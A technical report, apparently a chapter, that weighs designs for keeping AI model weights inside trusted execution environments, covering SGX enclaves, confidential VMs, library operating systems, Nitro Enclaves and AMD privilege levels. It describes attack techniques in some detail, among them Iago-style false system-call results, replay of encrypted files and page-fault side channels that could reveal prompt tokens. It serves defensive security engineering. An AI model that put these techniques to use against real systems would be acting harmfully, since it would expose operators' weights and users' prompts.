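RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five levels of security for AI developers. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to protect against highly capable attackers, including state intelligence services. At SL4, the TEE that holds the weights "will only run prespecified and audited signed code". That code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the model's response. The weights' encryption key must be created in the TEE and never leave it, and the TEE must resist physical attack.

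SL5 includes everything in SL4 and also requires developers to keep the weights in either a completely isolated network or a specialised device whose hardware permits only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND expected production systems to use the device, but knew of none that existed. RAND made the SL4 rule conditional on availability because confidential computing on GPUs was not ready for production in mid-2024. Meta has since put it into production, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls confidential computing a critical priority for protecting weights.

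Enclaves and CVMs can both run "prespecified" and "signed" code. An enclave with all its code in the initial pages meets both conditions almost automatically. A CVM needs a guest operating system that refuses to run any program not on an approved list. Either design can fail if it contains an interpreter, such as Python's. The interpreter's hash stays the same whatever script it runs, so the system must measure the scripts too.

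The term "audited" is harder to apply, and RAND sets no limit on the code's length. Reviewers can read Signal's enclave in full, but they can't realistically read all 2.3 million lines that Misono and colleagues counted in a guest kernel. They could check the kernel's configuration and rely on years of public scrutiny for the rest. Whether that counts as an audit is a matter of judgement, and the four-year-old flaw in KVM is a reason for caution.

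Patching deadlines make a kernel inside the TEE harder to maintain. RAND's SL3, whose requirements also apply at SL4 and SL5, requires production systems to install critical security updates within seven days. Each critical kernel patch would need a new audit, signature and measurement in that time, which isn't necessary if the kernel is outside the TEE.

Machine-learning platforms are an obstacle as well as the kernel. RAND expects popular ones to fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages. A developer would have to secure them at great effort or write a replacement. An enclave containing PyTorch therefore has much the same problem as a CVM containing PyTorch. An enclave that only guards the key that decrypts the weights is easy to audit, but it meets the rule only if the code that uses the decrypted weights is also audited and runs in a TEE.

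Under a strict reading of "audited", the best candidate is a purpose-built inference program with few dependencies, running in an enclave or in a CVM with a very small guest operating system. An ordinary Linux guest running standard inference software qualifies only under a loose reading.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a later draft standard, keeps RAND's emphasis on code but does not specify a type of TEE. It requires systems with direct access to weights to run minimal software, all of which must pass testing and be signed. The "Weight Enclaves" that contain these systems are isolated network zones inside one building and are unrelated to SGX.

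### What real programs add

Signal kept its enclave small partly by avoiding files. SGX can encrypt an enclave's data for the operating system to store, which is called sealing, but the operating system can later return an older copy. An old copy of Signal's data could restore guesses that an attacker had already used. Signal therefore keeps all the data in memory and copies it across seven servers in different places. This is practical because each user's data takes up little space. In tests, the data for 100 million users took up 18.5 gigabytes on each server.

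Most programs need files, and many also start other programs, share memory with them and open network connections. A library operating system inside the enclave intercepts the application's system calls, handles some itself and passes others to the host through OCALLs. Developers can package the library operating system and the application as a container, a standard bundle of an application and its files, and run the application without changing or recompiling it.

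Liu and colleagues describe three such systems for SGX. Gramine and Mystikos put each process, or running program, in its own enclave. Occlum puts all of an application's processes in one. Data moves between processes about ten times faster in Occlum than in Gramine, but the enclave does not separate Occlum's processes from one another. Occlum's first version separated them with extra checks that relied on an Intel processor feature. Intel later withdrew the feature, and Occlum's developers removed support for it.

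The available size figures count different things:

| Software inside the boundary | Size | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| Signal's enclave | About 8,800 lines | Signal's C++ code. Connell and colleagues name the Open Enclave framework and Intel's SGX software separately |
| Enclave with Gramine | 169 system calls | Linux system calls that Gramine supports, not lines of code |
| Enclave with Occlum | 163 system calls | 158 from Linux and 5 of Occlum's own |
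| Enclave with Mystikos | 203 system calls | 179 from Linux and 24 of Mystikos's own |
| Linux guest on SEV-SNP | About 2.5 million lines | 2.3 million for a general-purpose kernel and 0.2 million for firmware, without services or applications |

The Linux figure comes from Misono and colleagues, who used a general-purpose kernel, so it is a rough upper limit for a minimal guest. It is about 280 times Signal's count, but that ratio exaggerates the difference because Signal's count excludes the framework and libraries in its enclave. If those added 100,000 lines, a number chosen only for illustration, the ratio would fall to about 23.

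For the library operating systems, Liu and colleagues counted system calls rather than lines of code. A fair line count would include the runtime, the standard C library and everything else the application loads. The number of system calls shows how much of Linux's behaviour a small project has to reproduce correctly. It doesn't show how much reaches the host, since Occlum handles most of the calls inside the enclave.

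### False answers from the operating system

Programs normally trust the results of system calls. In an Iago attack, a hostile kernel returns false results to make a protected program harm itself. For example, a program might request up to 100 bytes from a file, and the kernel might report that it read 5,000. If the program uses that number without checking it, it may read or copy far beyond the end of its buffer.

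Some false answers are easy to detect, while others look perfectly normal:

| False answer | Possible harm | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| More bytes than the program requested | The program goes past the end of its buffer | Compare the result with the request |
| "New" memory that is already in use | The program overwrites its own data | Manage enclave memory inside the enclave |
| Altered file contents | The program acts on false data | Encrypt the file and check a cryptographic tag |
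| An old but genuine file | A used guess or an old password becomes valid again | Keep a trusted version counter, or keep the data in memory |
| A false time | The program accepts an expired certificate | Get signed time from a trusted server |

A library operating system can apply these defences for every application that uses it. If the library's own code is correct, this is better than leaving each developer to write the checks.

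### Testing the container layers

Liu and colleagues tested Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos on SGX, as well as Confidential Containers (CoCo), which runs containers inside CVMs on SEV-SNP or TDX. One part of their tool, TBouncer, runs inside the TEE and makes system calls with many different arguments. Another part runs on the host, where it intercepts the calls that reach the host's kernel and sends back altered responses. For CoCo, it also alters the data that virtual devices place in the guest's shared memory. TBouncer compares the records from both sides and looks for crashes, failed checks and inconsistent results.

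TBouncer tested each of the three SGX systems for two hours and CoCo for 24 hours. New findings had largely stopped after about one hour on the SGX systems and 12 hours on CoCo. TBouncer exercised all the standard Linux calls that the SGX systems support, but not the extra calls that Occlum and Mystikos add. On CoCo, it covered 248 system calls and all five types of virtual device.

The researchers found twelve bugs, plus three flaws that their tables list separately and that received CVE numbers, the identifiers used in a public catalogue of security flaws:

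| System | Bugs | CVEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramine | 1 | 1 | Coordination data in memory the host can change; replay of unfinished files |
| Occlum | 8 | 1 | Write access to read-only file mappings; replay of old files |
| Mystikos | 2 | 0 | Crashes when memory runs out; unencrypted files shared with the host |
| CoCo | 1 | 1 | Unverified storage; an unchecked length in a network driver |

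A flaw in how Gramine handles encrypted files shows why encryption alone is not enough. Gramine keeps part of an encrypted file in a cache inside the enclave and writes unfinished versions to disk when the cache fills up. The host can save one of these versions and return it later. If the file holds the settings for the Redis database, the unfinished version may lack the line that requires a password, and an attacker could get in without one. Intel's patch allows a larger cache, so unfinished versions reach the disk less often, but the host can still replay any that do.

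Occlum had eight of the twelve bugs even though it is written in Rust, which prevents many memory errors but can't ensure that a system call behaves as it should on Linux. In one case, an application requested write access to a read-only file mapping and Occlum wrongly granted it. Liu and colleagues group this with Iago-style attacks, but the error came from Occlum's own code. A hostile host would still need a way to make the application request that access, so the bug count probably overstates what the host can do by itself.

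The results show that adding a library operating system brings back many of the problems that a bare enclave avoids. But the bug counts don't rank the four systems by safety, because the bugs vary greatly in severity. TBouncer also measured how many interfaces it had exercised, not how much of the code behind them it had run, and a few hours of testing will miss flaws that need an unusual sequence of events. The developers confirmed the risks and have fixed, mitigated, discussed or published the examples in the paper.

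Liu and colleagues also found problems in container deployment software, which often runs outside the TEE but determines the application's files, settings and commands. In some deployments, the host could use an ordinary management command to run a program of its choice inside the TEE. Neither an SGX enclave nor a CVM prevents this unless the code inside checks the instructions it receives against a policy that the owner has approved.

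### Leaks through page faults

An enclave can reveal secrets even when every answer from the kernel is correct, because the operating system still controls the page tables for the enclave's memory. The operating system can mark a page as missing. When the enclave tries to use that page, the processor stops the enclave and reports which page it was, though not the exact address. The operating system can repeat this to record the order in which the program uses its pages.

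That order can reveal a user's prompt. A language model first looks up each token, a word or part of a word, in a large table. In the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2, each row of the table has 4,096 numbers. At two bytes per number, a row takes up 8,192 bytes, or exactly two pages. If the rows line up with the page boundaries, a complete record of the pages used would identify every token in the prompt. This is a calculation, not a demonstrated attack, and the attacker would first have to find the table in memory.

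SGX's threat model excludes such side channels, as *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* points out, so developers have to provide their own defences. The most reliable defence is to make the program use memory in the same way whatever the secret is. Signal's enclave does this for the contents of users' secrets, but it does not try to hide which user is recovering a key. A language model could read the whole table for every token, though this would slow it down.

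Intel has also added AEX-Notify, which lets an enclave run its own code after an interruption. Constable and colleagues explain that it counters a technique for stopping an enclave after every instruction. This makes precise spying harder, but when the enclave triggers a page fault, the operating system still learns which page was missing.

A CVM can also leak its memory access pattern through page faults. On SEV-SNP, the hypervisor controls the nested page tables, so it can cause faults and see which pages the guest accesses. The guest kernel's own activity may make this record harder to interpret, but a determined attacker can filter out much of it.

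### System calls or virtual devices

A bare enclave with a few purpose-built calls has the safest boundary. Signal's enclave mostly exchanges encrypted messages with the host and never depends on the host to store its data. An enclave with a library operating system has a much wider boundary, and that boundary is the fair one to compare with a CVM's virtual devices.

System calls follow complicated rules about files, memory, time and communication between programs. When a library operating system passes a call to the host, it must check whether the host's result is consistent with all the earlier ones. A CVM's kernel implements most of these rules itself. It runs the file system inside the guest and uses the host only to store blocks of data or carry network packets. The guest can encrypt both, and the driver has a smaller set of addresses, lengths and flags to check.

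The host also learns more from system calls than from requests to an encrypted virtual disk. Liu and colleagues note that the host can see which file an SGX container opens and which part it reads, even when the contents are encrypted. With an encrypted virtual disk, the host sees which blocks the guest uses but not the file names. Occlum avoids much of the system-call leak by keeping its file system inside the enclave, which makes its boundary more like that of a virtual disk.

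Virtual devices also have serious flaws. CoCo's network driver failed to check a length the host supplied, which could let the host corrupt the guest kernel's memory and perhaps run its own code there. A hostile host can also attack a CVM through interrupts, configuration data and other interfaces that Liu and colleagues did not test as thoroughly. The guest also has far more code behind its boundary where a mistake might matter.

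A system-call boundary is therefore not safer than a virtual-device boundary, and it is probably less safe for programs that rely heavily on files and multiple processes. An enclave with a library operating system still contains less code than a full Linux guest. Gramine's developers have tried to combine this smaller codebase with a virtual-device boundary in Gramine-TDX, which runs the library operating system as the guest of a CVM.

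## The case for keeping the virtual machine but cutting down the guest

Designers can keep a CVM's hardware boundary and its support for ordinary Linux programs while deleting most of the guest operating system. Supporters argue that this gives much of an enclave's benefit for far less work, because a server that runs one program never uses most of its operating system. But an AI server needs some of the largest parts, including the kernel and the GPU driver.

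### Removing parts of a Linux guest

The kernel is a natural place to start cutting. Linux has more than 15,000 configuration options, and general distributions such as Ubuntu enable thousands of them so that one kernel works on almost any computer. A cloud guest has only a few virtual devices, so its builder can leave out the drivers for everything else. Intel advises builders of TDX guests to disable unneeded complex features that take input from the host, but warns that disabling some of them "is not straightforward".

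Kuvaiskii, Stavrakakis and colleagues (2024), in *Gramine-TDX*, compared three Linux kernels with a much smaller replacement of their own. They counted the lines of code compiled into each kernel and used an automated checker to find where each kernel reads input from the host while running.

| Kernel | Program size | Lines of code | Places that read host input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu 22.04 | 68 MB | 2,048,000 | 15,628 |
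| Linux patched and configured for TDX | 56 MB | 2,046,000 | 1,098 |
| Linux configured for Firecracker, Amazon's lightweight virtual machines | 27 MB | 1,067,000 | 911 |
| Gramine-TDX | 1.2 MB | 57,000 | 177 |

The input counts are estimates, because the checker can flag harmless code and miss dangerous code. Even so, they show that code size and attack surface can change separately. The TDX kernel has almost as much code as Ubuntu's but 93% fewer host inputs, because its patches and settings limit what the guest accepts from the host. The Firecracker kernel has about half as much code as the TDX kernel but only 17% fewer inputs. Against a hostile host, restricting input seems to achieve more than deleting features. Deleting features helps more against someone who already controls a program in the guest, since each optional feature may add kernel code that the program can call.

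An ordinary server keeps writing to its own disk, so a measurement taken at startup soon goes out of date. AWS's *Sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* shows a common solution, which is to put the kernel, the initial file system and the startup settings in one signed file and make the main file system read-only. Programs that need to write to directories such as /etc or /var use a temporary layer in memory, which disappears at shutdown.

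The Linux feature dm-verity checks the read-only part. It divides the file system into 4-kilobyte blocks and hashes each one. It packs these 32-byte hashes into new blocks, 128 to a block, then hashes those blocks and repeats until one hash is left. Only this last hash needs to be in the measured startup files. Three levels of hash blocks cover 128³ data blocks, or 8 gigabytes, so the kernel can check any block in an 8-gigabyte image by hashing that block and three others. The host can still alter the disk, but the guest will reject any altered block.

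The builder can remove the package manager, which has little use on a read-only system, and the login services. The sample in AWS's *Build the sample Amazon Linux 2023 image description* removes remote login through SSH, Amazon's own connection service and the serial console. In *Isolate data from your own operators*, AWS also recommends a firewall inside the guest and access only through authenticated, authorised and logged commands. These steps matter most against an operator with legitimate access. Until AWS (2025) introduced attestation for whole virtual machines, its customers could shut out their own operators but could not verify that a particular machine was set up that way.

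Finally, the guest can run just one application. Jarkas, Ko and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEED* that a CVM usually serves one customer, so it has little need for the parts of Linux that keep users apart. Their system links a patched Linux kernel, the standard C library and a container runtime into a single 22 MB file, compared with about 690 MB for a typical CVM. The system still runs ordinary containers. For the runtime, they cut the core library of an existing one, crun, from 26,529 lines to 14,708.

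Jarkas and colleagues call the result small enough to audit line by line, but this is doubtful because the Firecracker kernel, which is about the same size at 27 MB, has more than a million lines. They also removed seccomp, a filter that limits which system calls a program may make, and moved the container runtime into the kernel. Both changes could weaken the guest by removing barriers that might contain a remote user who has taken over the application. SEED's threat model excludes attacks through the application, but these are a central concern on an AI server that processes strangers' prompts.

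Giving every application its own guest also uses memory. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (Sabanic, Misono and colleagues, 2025) found that 500 small programs in separate CVMs needed about 168 GB, or 340 MB each, compared with 8.5 GB in total for ordinary lightweight virtual machines. This overhead is serious for a company running hundreds of tiny services, but trivial for a server that holds one large language model.

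### Replacing Linux with a library operating system

Gramine-TDX goes furthest by removing Linux altogether. It adds 17,000 lines to Gramine's library operating system, which has about 40,000, so that the library can boot as the kernel of a TDX guest. It runs unmodified Linux programs written in languages such as C, Python and Java. The processor also stops the application from accessing the kernel's memory, a barrier that Gramine lacks in an SGX enclave.

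Much of the reduction comes from moving work to the host. A Linux guest runs its own file system and network software, whereas Gramine-TDX sends file and connection requests to two helper programs on the host. These requests travel through virtual devices but resemble the system calls that an SGX enclave passes to the host, so the host can see which files the application opens. Gramine-TDX encrypts the contents of files that the developer marks as sensitive, and applications must encrypt their own network traffic.

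While an application runs, the host's input arrives through five message queues, three regions of device memory and one interrupt. Kuvaiskii and colleagues estimate that only about 5,000 of the 57,000 lines of code need special hardening against this input. The kernel copies each control value into private memory before checking it, accepts only one device layout, and stops if the host departs from the expected protocol. Kuvaiskii and colleagues conclude that the attacker has no attack surface left. That is too strong for a system with 177 input points, and the host can still replace an encrypted file with an old copy after a restart.

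Attestation is simple because there is so little to measure:

1. The TDX module measures the firmware, a minimal program called TD-Shim.
2. The firmware measures the part of Gramine-TDX that starts first.
3. That part measures the manifest, a file containing the application's settings and the hashes of the library operating system, the application and its libraries.
4. Gramine-TDX checks each of these files against the manifest when it opens them.

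A remote party needs to compare only three measurements, since the manifest covers the remaining software.

Kuvaiskii and colleagues also ran AI models on the processor. On average, Gramine-TDX was less than 10% slower than running directly on the machine. With more threads, the loss reached 24% for PyTorch and 87% for Candle, a small framework running a Llama model, though an ordinary Linux guest on TDX did no better on Candle. Files copied at only 5–6% of normal speed because the file driver handles one request at a time. With the same slowdown, loading a 140 GB model from a disk that reads 2 GB a second would take about 20 minutes instead of 70 seconds.

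A tiny kernel doesn't guarantee a quick start either. *REDUCIO* (Ramaswamy, Zhang and Ahmad, 2026) lists startup times of 3.0 seconds for Gramine-TDX, 6.8 seconds for a standard CVM built with Kata Containers, and 0.33 seconds for a lightweight version of that CVM.

Gramine-TDX can't replace Linux in the example machine, mainly because it supports only one process and can't use a GPU. It would suit the server that releases the key for the weights, or a small model that runs on the CPU.

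### Amazon's Nitro Enclaves

Nitro Enclaves, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, are a commercial example of a stripped virtual machine, and one of Signal's three server groups runs in them. Despite the name, each one has its own Linux kernel. A customer creates an enclave by giving it some of the processor cores and memory of a rented virtual machine, called the parent. AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?* describes a "highly-constrained" virtual machine with no persistent storage, login or external network. The enclave's only connection is a local socket to the parent.

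An enclave can still get a decryption key from Amazon's key service, much as the CVM in the example machine does. The enclave sends its request through the socket to a proxy on the parent, which forwards it to the key service. The parent also carries the encrypted reply but can't read it.

Connecting the two services also creates risks. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) warns that an outside service brings new threats even when the same company provides it.

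Removing devices also gives developers other work. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) explains that files take up memory because there is no disk, so a user who can store unlimited data could crash the enclave. Without a network, the enclave can't get the time from the internet and has to use the hypervisor's clock. Trail of Bits also advises developers to treat the whole enclave as compromised if any component is. This is sensible when planning for a breach, but Linux's internal barriers may still slow an attacker.

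Even an administrator with full control of the parent can't read the enclave's memory. This protects the customer's secrets from the customer's own operators and from a remote user who breaks into the parent, but not from a malicious hypervisor. The hypervisor enforces the isolation and supplies the clock, and Trail of Bits assumes in its threat model that it is honest and works correctly. Anyone who relies on a Nitro Enclave is therefore trusting Amazon's hypervisor. In the threat model for SEV-SNP and TDX, the host is hostile, and a Nitro Enclave would offer no protection.

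In the presentation *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Amazon vice president Wilson (2026) acknowledges this dependence, stating that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". Wilson argues that Amazon has earned this trust with a minimal hypervisor that staff can't log in to, a favourable outside review by NCC Group and a formal proof. The computer-checked proof runs to 330,000 lines and covers the Nitro Isolation Engine, a new component that keeps virtual machines apart.

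Few hypervisors have such strong evidence behind them. But according to AWS, the proof so far covers only the core operations for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. The proof also can't reassure a customer who suspects that Amazon has replaced the proved software, because the replacement could falsely report what is running. SEV-SNP customers have to trust AMD, but AMD does not usually run the server, so an attack by the cloud provider would need a flaw in AMD's technology or AMD's help.

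For AI models that need accelerators, Amazon offers attestation for whole virtual machines with GPUs or AI chips. Customers can combine it with the stripped Linux image, but they still depend on Amazon's hypervisor.

### A container, a pod or a whole node

Kubernetes users can draw the boundary around a single container, a pod or a node. A pod is a group of one or more containers that Kubernetes starts together and that share a network address. A node is a machine that runs pods.

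Targon, which rents out AI servers owned by strangers, protects a whole node. This lets existing tools keep working, but the CVM must then hold the kernel, the container engine, the Kubernetes agent, the networking and monitoring software, and every pod on the machine. One kernel flaw could expose all of them. Whoever controls the cluster may also be able to start new containers on the node or run commands in existing ones, which gives them much the same power as an operator.

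CoCo usually gives each pod its own CVM. The Kubernetes agent and much of the container engine run outside it. The guest still needs a kernel, software to fetch and unpack container images, and an agent that starts containers at the host's request if the owner's policy allows it.

Container software can be larger than the kernel. Sabanic and colleagues counted 8.0 million lines of runtime code for Kata Containers, the project on which CoCo builds, and 1.8 million for its guest kernel. Part of that runtime runs on the host, so a CoCo guest does not contain all 8.0 million lines.

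*Arca* (Lu, Sun and colleagues, January 2026) presents a research system that protects a single container's workload. The system reverses CoCo's arrangement by having an ordinary container on the host start a TEE that runs only the sensitive program. If an attacker breaks into one program, the others remain in separate TEEs. The drawback is that every container needs its own kernel on TDX and SEV.

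Lu and colleagues describe Arca's trusted code as "application-level only", but that doesn't fit their TDX and SEV versions, which both place firmware, a trimmed Linux kernel and an initial file system inside the CVM. These versions reduce the trusted code by leaving out the container software. The paper gives no line counts, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

They compared Arca with CoCo using UnixBench, a set of small tests of basic operating-system tasks:

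| Platform | Where Arca was faster | Where the two were about equal |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Switching between tasks (the largest gain), system calls, starting programs, file operations, basic arithmetic | Floating-point arithmetic; passing data between programs, where Arca was slightly slower |
| AMD SEV | Small gains in switching between tasks, system calls and file operations | Most other tests |

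Lu and colleagues attribute the gains to fewer layers inside the guest. This explains the system call results better than those for basic arithmetic, which rarely involves the operating system, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. The AMD server used an EPYC 7401, a first-generation chip without SEV-SNP's page checks, so its results are weak evidence about current CVMs. On SGX, Lu and colleagues compared Arca with programs built directly on Intel's development kit. Arca handled many threads better but was much slower at reading and writing files.

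These tests suggest that removing container software needn't slow a guest down, but they don't measure how hard either system is to attack. In the example machine, the choice between a pod and a container makes little difference because the CVM runs only one application, though a whole node would be harder to justify.

### What Apple and Meta removed

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's iPhone or Mac. According to the security design that Apple published in June 2024, it runs on servers with Apple's own chips and a reduced operating system built from parts of iOS and macOS. Apple left out remote shells and the general tools that administrators use to inspect a running system. Its engineers receive only a limited set of predefined metrics and logs. The server deletes a user's data after answering, and each restart creates a new key for its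 data storage, so any data left from before the restart is unreadable.

Private Cloud Compute treats the whole physical server as the protected area rather than running a CVM on an untrusted host. Apple designs the chip, the server and the operating system, so users depend on Apple much as Nitro customers depend on Amazon. The design shows how little administration a large AI service needs, but few other companies could build something similar.

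Meta started from standard parts and made similar cuts to its WhatsApp service. Both companies still kept some monitoring, which in Meta's case was a diagnostics service and filtered logs.

### Cutting down the example machine

The builder of the example machine could treat its layers as follows:

| Layer | What to do | What the operator loses |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | Keep, but use a minimal version | Support for unusual startup methods |
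| Kernel | Keep, with only the necessary drivers and features | The ability to add devices or features later |
| GPU driver | Keep | Nothing |
| Disk encryption | Remove, and use a verified read-only disk with temporary files in memory | Saved logs, crash records and a local copy of the weights |
| Management agent | Remove, and replace with a program that sends out a few fixed metrics | Remote configuration, diagnostics and quick repairs |
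| Container runtime | Remove, and start the inference server directly | The option of updating the application without rebuilding the image |
| Inference server | Keep, without unused features and libraries | Support for some models and file formats |

The builder can remove disk encryption only if nothing on the disk is secret. The weights don't need to be stored there, because the guest can fetch them encrypted and decrypt them in memory. If the builder removes the container runtime, the inference server should still run under the restrictions that the runtime applied, such as the system-call filter.

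The builder could also replace the network card with a socket to a proxy outside the guest, as Nitro does. The proxy would carry encrypted traffic that it could not read. This would remove a driver and much of the kernel's network code from the guest, but the builder would have to run the proxy as an additional program, and the host could still see when messages arrive and how large they are.

With the invented values from the earlier risk model, removing the agent and halving the kernel's 2% risk lowers the total risk from 7.8% to 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or about 6%. Removing the kernel as well would lower it to 5%, so the stripped guest gets about two-thirds of the possible reduction. This assumes that halving the kernel's code halves its chance of failure, but the host-input counts give reason to doubt that.

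Debugging becomes slower. Engineers can't log in to a failing server or copy its memory, which may contain prompts and weights. They have to reproduce the fault on a test machine with artificial data. They can build a version of the image with debugging tools, but it will have a different measurement, and the key server must refuse to give it the key to the real weights. Some faults appear only under real traffic, and engineers may never reproduce those.

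Monitoring is easier to preserve. The host can report processor use and network traffic from outside, while the guest sends out a short list of numbers such as error counts, response times and GPU temperature. The builder has to choose these numbers in advance, so the operator must release a new image if they need another metric to diagnose an unexpected problem. Fixed numbers are safer than free-form logs, which can easily include part of a prompt, but they leave investigators with much less evidence after a break-in.

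Emergency patching changes the most. On an ordinary server, an administrator can install a fix or switch off a vulnerable feature within minutes. Here, even a one-line change requires a new image with a new measurement. The operator must build and test the image, configure the key server and users' devices to accept it, and restart every machine. For example, restarting 200 servers in batches of 20, at 15 minutes per batch, takes two and a half hours for the restarts alone. That is well within RAND's seven-day limit for critical updates, but it is slow if attackers are already using the flaw.

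The operator must then withdraw approval of the old image. The host chooses which image to start, so until the key server rejects the old measurement, a hostile host can start the vulnerable version again and receive the key to the weights.

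## The case for distrusting the guest operating system from inside the VM

A Linux guest's kernel can read every secret in the CVM, no matter how much designers strip out of the guest. A fourth position accepts a full guest operating system but adds a small module inside the CVM that blocks the kernel from the memory holding the secrets, much as the hardware blocks the host. An attacker who takes over the kernel then needs a second flaw to get the secrets, and the operator keeps most of the usual tools.

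### AMD's four privilege levels

SEV-SNP can divide a CVM into four virtual machine privilege levels (VMPLs), from VMPL0, the most powerful, down to VMPL3. These levels add to the ordinary separation between the kernel and applications. A kernel at VMPL3 still controls its applications, but the processor can stop it from reading memory reserved for VMPL0.

The Reverse Map Table, which records the owner of each physical page, also stores each level's permissions for that page. Ahmad, Ou and colleagues (2023), who designed an early system based on VMPLs, list four permissions: reading, writing, running application code and running kernel code. Software grants them from the top down, as Asad and colleagues describe:

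1. Software at VMPL0 accepts a new page from the hypervisor. VMPL0 then has full access to the page, and the other levels have none.
2. VMPL0 uses an instruction called RMPADJUST to give lower levels the permissions they need.
3. Software at a lower level can pass its permissions further down. It can't raise its own permissions or grant more than it has.
4. The processor checks the current level's permissions at every access and raises a fault if they don't allow it.

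Only software running at VMPL0 can accept pages or set up new virtual processors. If the guest kernel runs at a less privileged level, other software must do these jobs for it, usually a secure VM service module (SVSM), a small program that the hardware measures at launch. COCONUT-SVSM is an open-source example. An SVSM can also run services that need protection from the kernel, such as a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip that many computers use to record and sign measurements.

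Some CVMs have no SVSM. Their kernel runs at VMPL0, so the levels don't protect anything from it.

### How a call crosses levels

A virtual processor can't change its own level. The guest keeps a separate set of saved registers for each level, and the hypervisor switches levels by resuming the processor from a different set. A call from the kernel to the SVSM therefore passes through the hypervisor, which neither of them trusts:

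1. The kernel writes its request in private guest memory and sets a flag to show that a call is pending.
2. It asks the hypervisor, through a shared page, to run VMPL0, and then pauses. The processor encrypts and saves its registers.
3. The hypervisor resumes the virtual processor from VMPL0's saved registers.
4. The SVSM checks the flag and the request. It rejects, for example, a request to write to its own memory. It then does the work, stores the result and clears the flag.
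5. The SVSM pauses, and the hypervisor resumes the kernel. If the flag is still set, the SVSM never ran, and the kernel should try again.

The hypervisor can't edit the saved registers, so it can't give the kernel the SVSM's rights. It can still block switches between privilege levels, and it can observe when each call happens and how long it takes.

A compromised kernel can't pose as the SVSM to a remote party. Each attestation report includes a privilege level, and the hardware won't let software request a report for a level more privileged than its own.

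These switches are slow. Ahmad and colleagues measured about 7,100 processor cycles for each, compared with about 1,100 for an ordinary virtual machine's exit to the hypervisor. The SVSM is also an attractive target, because it runs at VMPL0, where it can access the whole guest, and must process requests from a kernel that may be hostile.

### Intel's TD partitioning

Intel's closest equivalent to VMPLs is TD partitioning, named after "trust domain", Intel's term for a TDX guest. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *The Road to Trust*, liken it to Arm's planes, which are in effect separate virtual machines that share one guest's memory. The most privileged plane can restrict what the others access. Wang and colleagues think designs based on VMPLs could be ported to both platforms.

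AMD and Intel differ mainly in who controls the isolation. AMD's processor checks VMPL permissions against the Reverse Map Table, and researchers can write their own software for VMPL0. On Intel, isolation depends on the TDX module, and the processor accepts only modules that Intel has signed. A design that requires changes to the module therefore needs Intel's cooperation.

Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg explain in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing* that a virtual TPM can run at a higher VMPL inside an AMD guest and in a separate trust domain on TDX.

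The four main designs below all run on AMD processors, so their measurements say little about the cost of TD partitioning.

### Four ways to use the levels

Veil (Ahmad and colleagues) and NestedSGX (Wang and colleagues) hide selected programs from the guest kernel. Cabin (Mei, Xia and colleagues, 2024) instead protects the kernel from untrusted programs. PS-UIE (Mao and Chang, 2026) uses the top level to control which programs may run.

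| Level | Veil | NestedSGX | Cabin | PS-UIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMPL0 | Monitor | Monitor and enclaves | Guest kernel and trusted programs | Monitor |
| VMPL1 | Protected services | Guest kernel and ordinary programs | Untrusted programs, with a small proxy kernel | Guest kernel and all programs |
| VMPL2 | Enclaves | Not used | As VMPL1 | Not used |
| VMPL3 | Guest kernel and ordinary programs | Not used | As VMPL1 | Not used |

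The monitor is the small trusted module, either an extended SVSM or the designers' own equivalent.

### Hiding programs from the kernel

Veil's users must trust AMD's hardware and startup software, and about 4,100 lines of monitor and service code. The first of Veil's three services protects the kernel's code by making it unwritable, preventing the kernel's data from running as code, and checking the signature of every new kernel module. The second stores audit logs that the kernel can add to but not change, so an intruder can't erase the record of how the break-in happened. The third runs enclaves.

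A Veil enclave works much like an SGX enclave. It also relies on the kernel for system calls, so it must encrypt anything secret before passing it out of the enclave.

Programs that used none of the services ran less than 2% slower. Protected logging slowed five programs by 1.4–18.7%. Enclaves slowed another five by 4.9–63.9%, depending largely on how often they left the enclave. Ahmad and colleagues also tried two attacks from the guest kernel, one on the monitor's page tables and one on the code of a protected kernel module. The CVM halted both times before the attack succeeded. These results show that the permissions work, but the attacks didn't test the monitor for flaws.

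Veil also isn't ready to protect real secrets. Its monitor lacks the cryptography needed to measure an enclave and communicate securely with a remote user. Each enclave can have only one thread, and Veil needs about 400 extra lines of code in the hypervisor, which a cloud customer can't normally change.

NestedSGX works with an unmodified hypervisor and supports multiple threads. It imitates SGX's instructions, so most programs written with Intel's development kit run without changes to their source code. It adds about 7,500 lines of code: 5,500 to AMD's existing SVSM, 800 for a driver in the guest kernel, and 1,200 to the development kit and Occlum. Users don't have to trust the driver, but they have to trust the whole SVSM, including the existing code that this count leaves out.

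Attestation takes two steps. First, the monitor creates a signing key pair and puts a hash of the public key in AMD's attestation report. Then it measures each enclave, and software with sole access to the private key signs the measurement. A remote party checks AMD's signature on the monitor and the monitor's signature on the enclave, and doesn't need to know what else the guest kernel has loaded.

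Calling an empty function in a NestedSGX enclave takes about 12 microseconds, roughly three times as long as in real SGX. The delay from one call per prompt would be negligible, but 10,000 calls a second would use 12% of a processor core. Tests that mostly involved computation or memory slowed by less than 2%, while the Redis database lost 15.7% of its throughput. Wang and colleagues present 15.7% as the upper limit for programs that do a lot of input and output, but reads in their own disk test ran at 65% of normal speed. Redis's response time also rose by about 55% near full load.

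NestedSGX runs its enclaves at VMPL0 to avoid extra switches. Page tables prevent the enclaves from accessing the monitor and the guest kernel, but a malicious enclave that exploited the monitor would control the whole guest. Wang and colleagues suggest moving the enclaves to VMPL1 and the guest kernel to VMPL3 if this is a concern.

### A compromised kernel in NestedSGX

Suppose the example machine keeps the key to the weights in a NestedSGX enclave. A remote attacker sends a malformed packet, exploits a flaw in the kernel's network code and gains full control of the kernel at VMPL1. The attacker then goes after the key:

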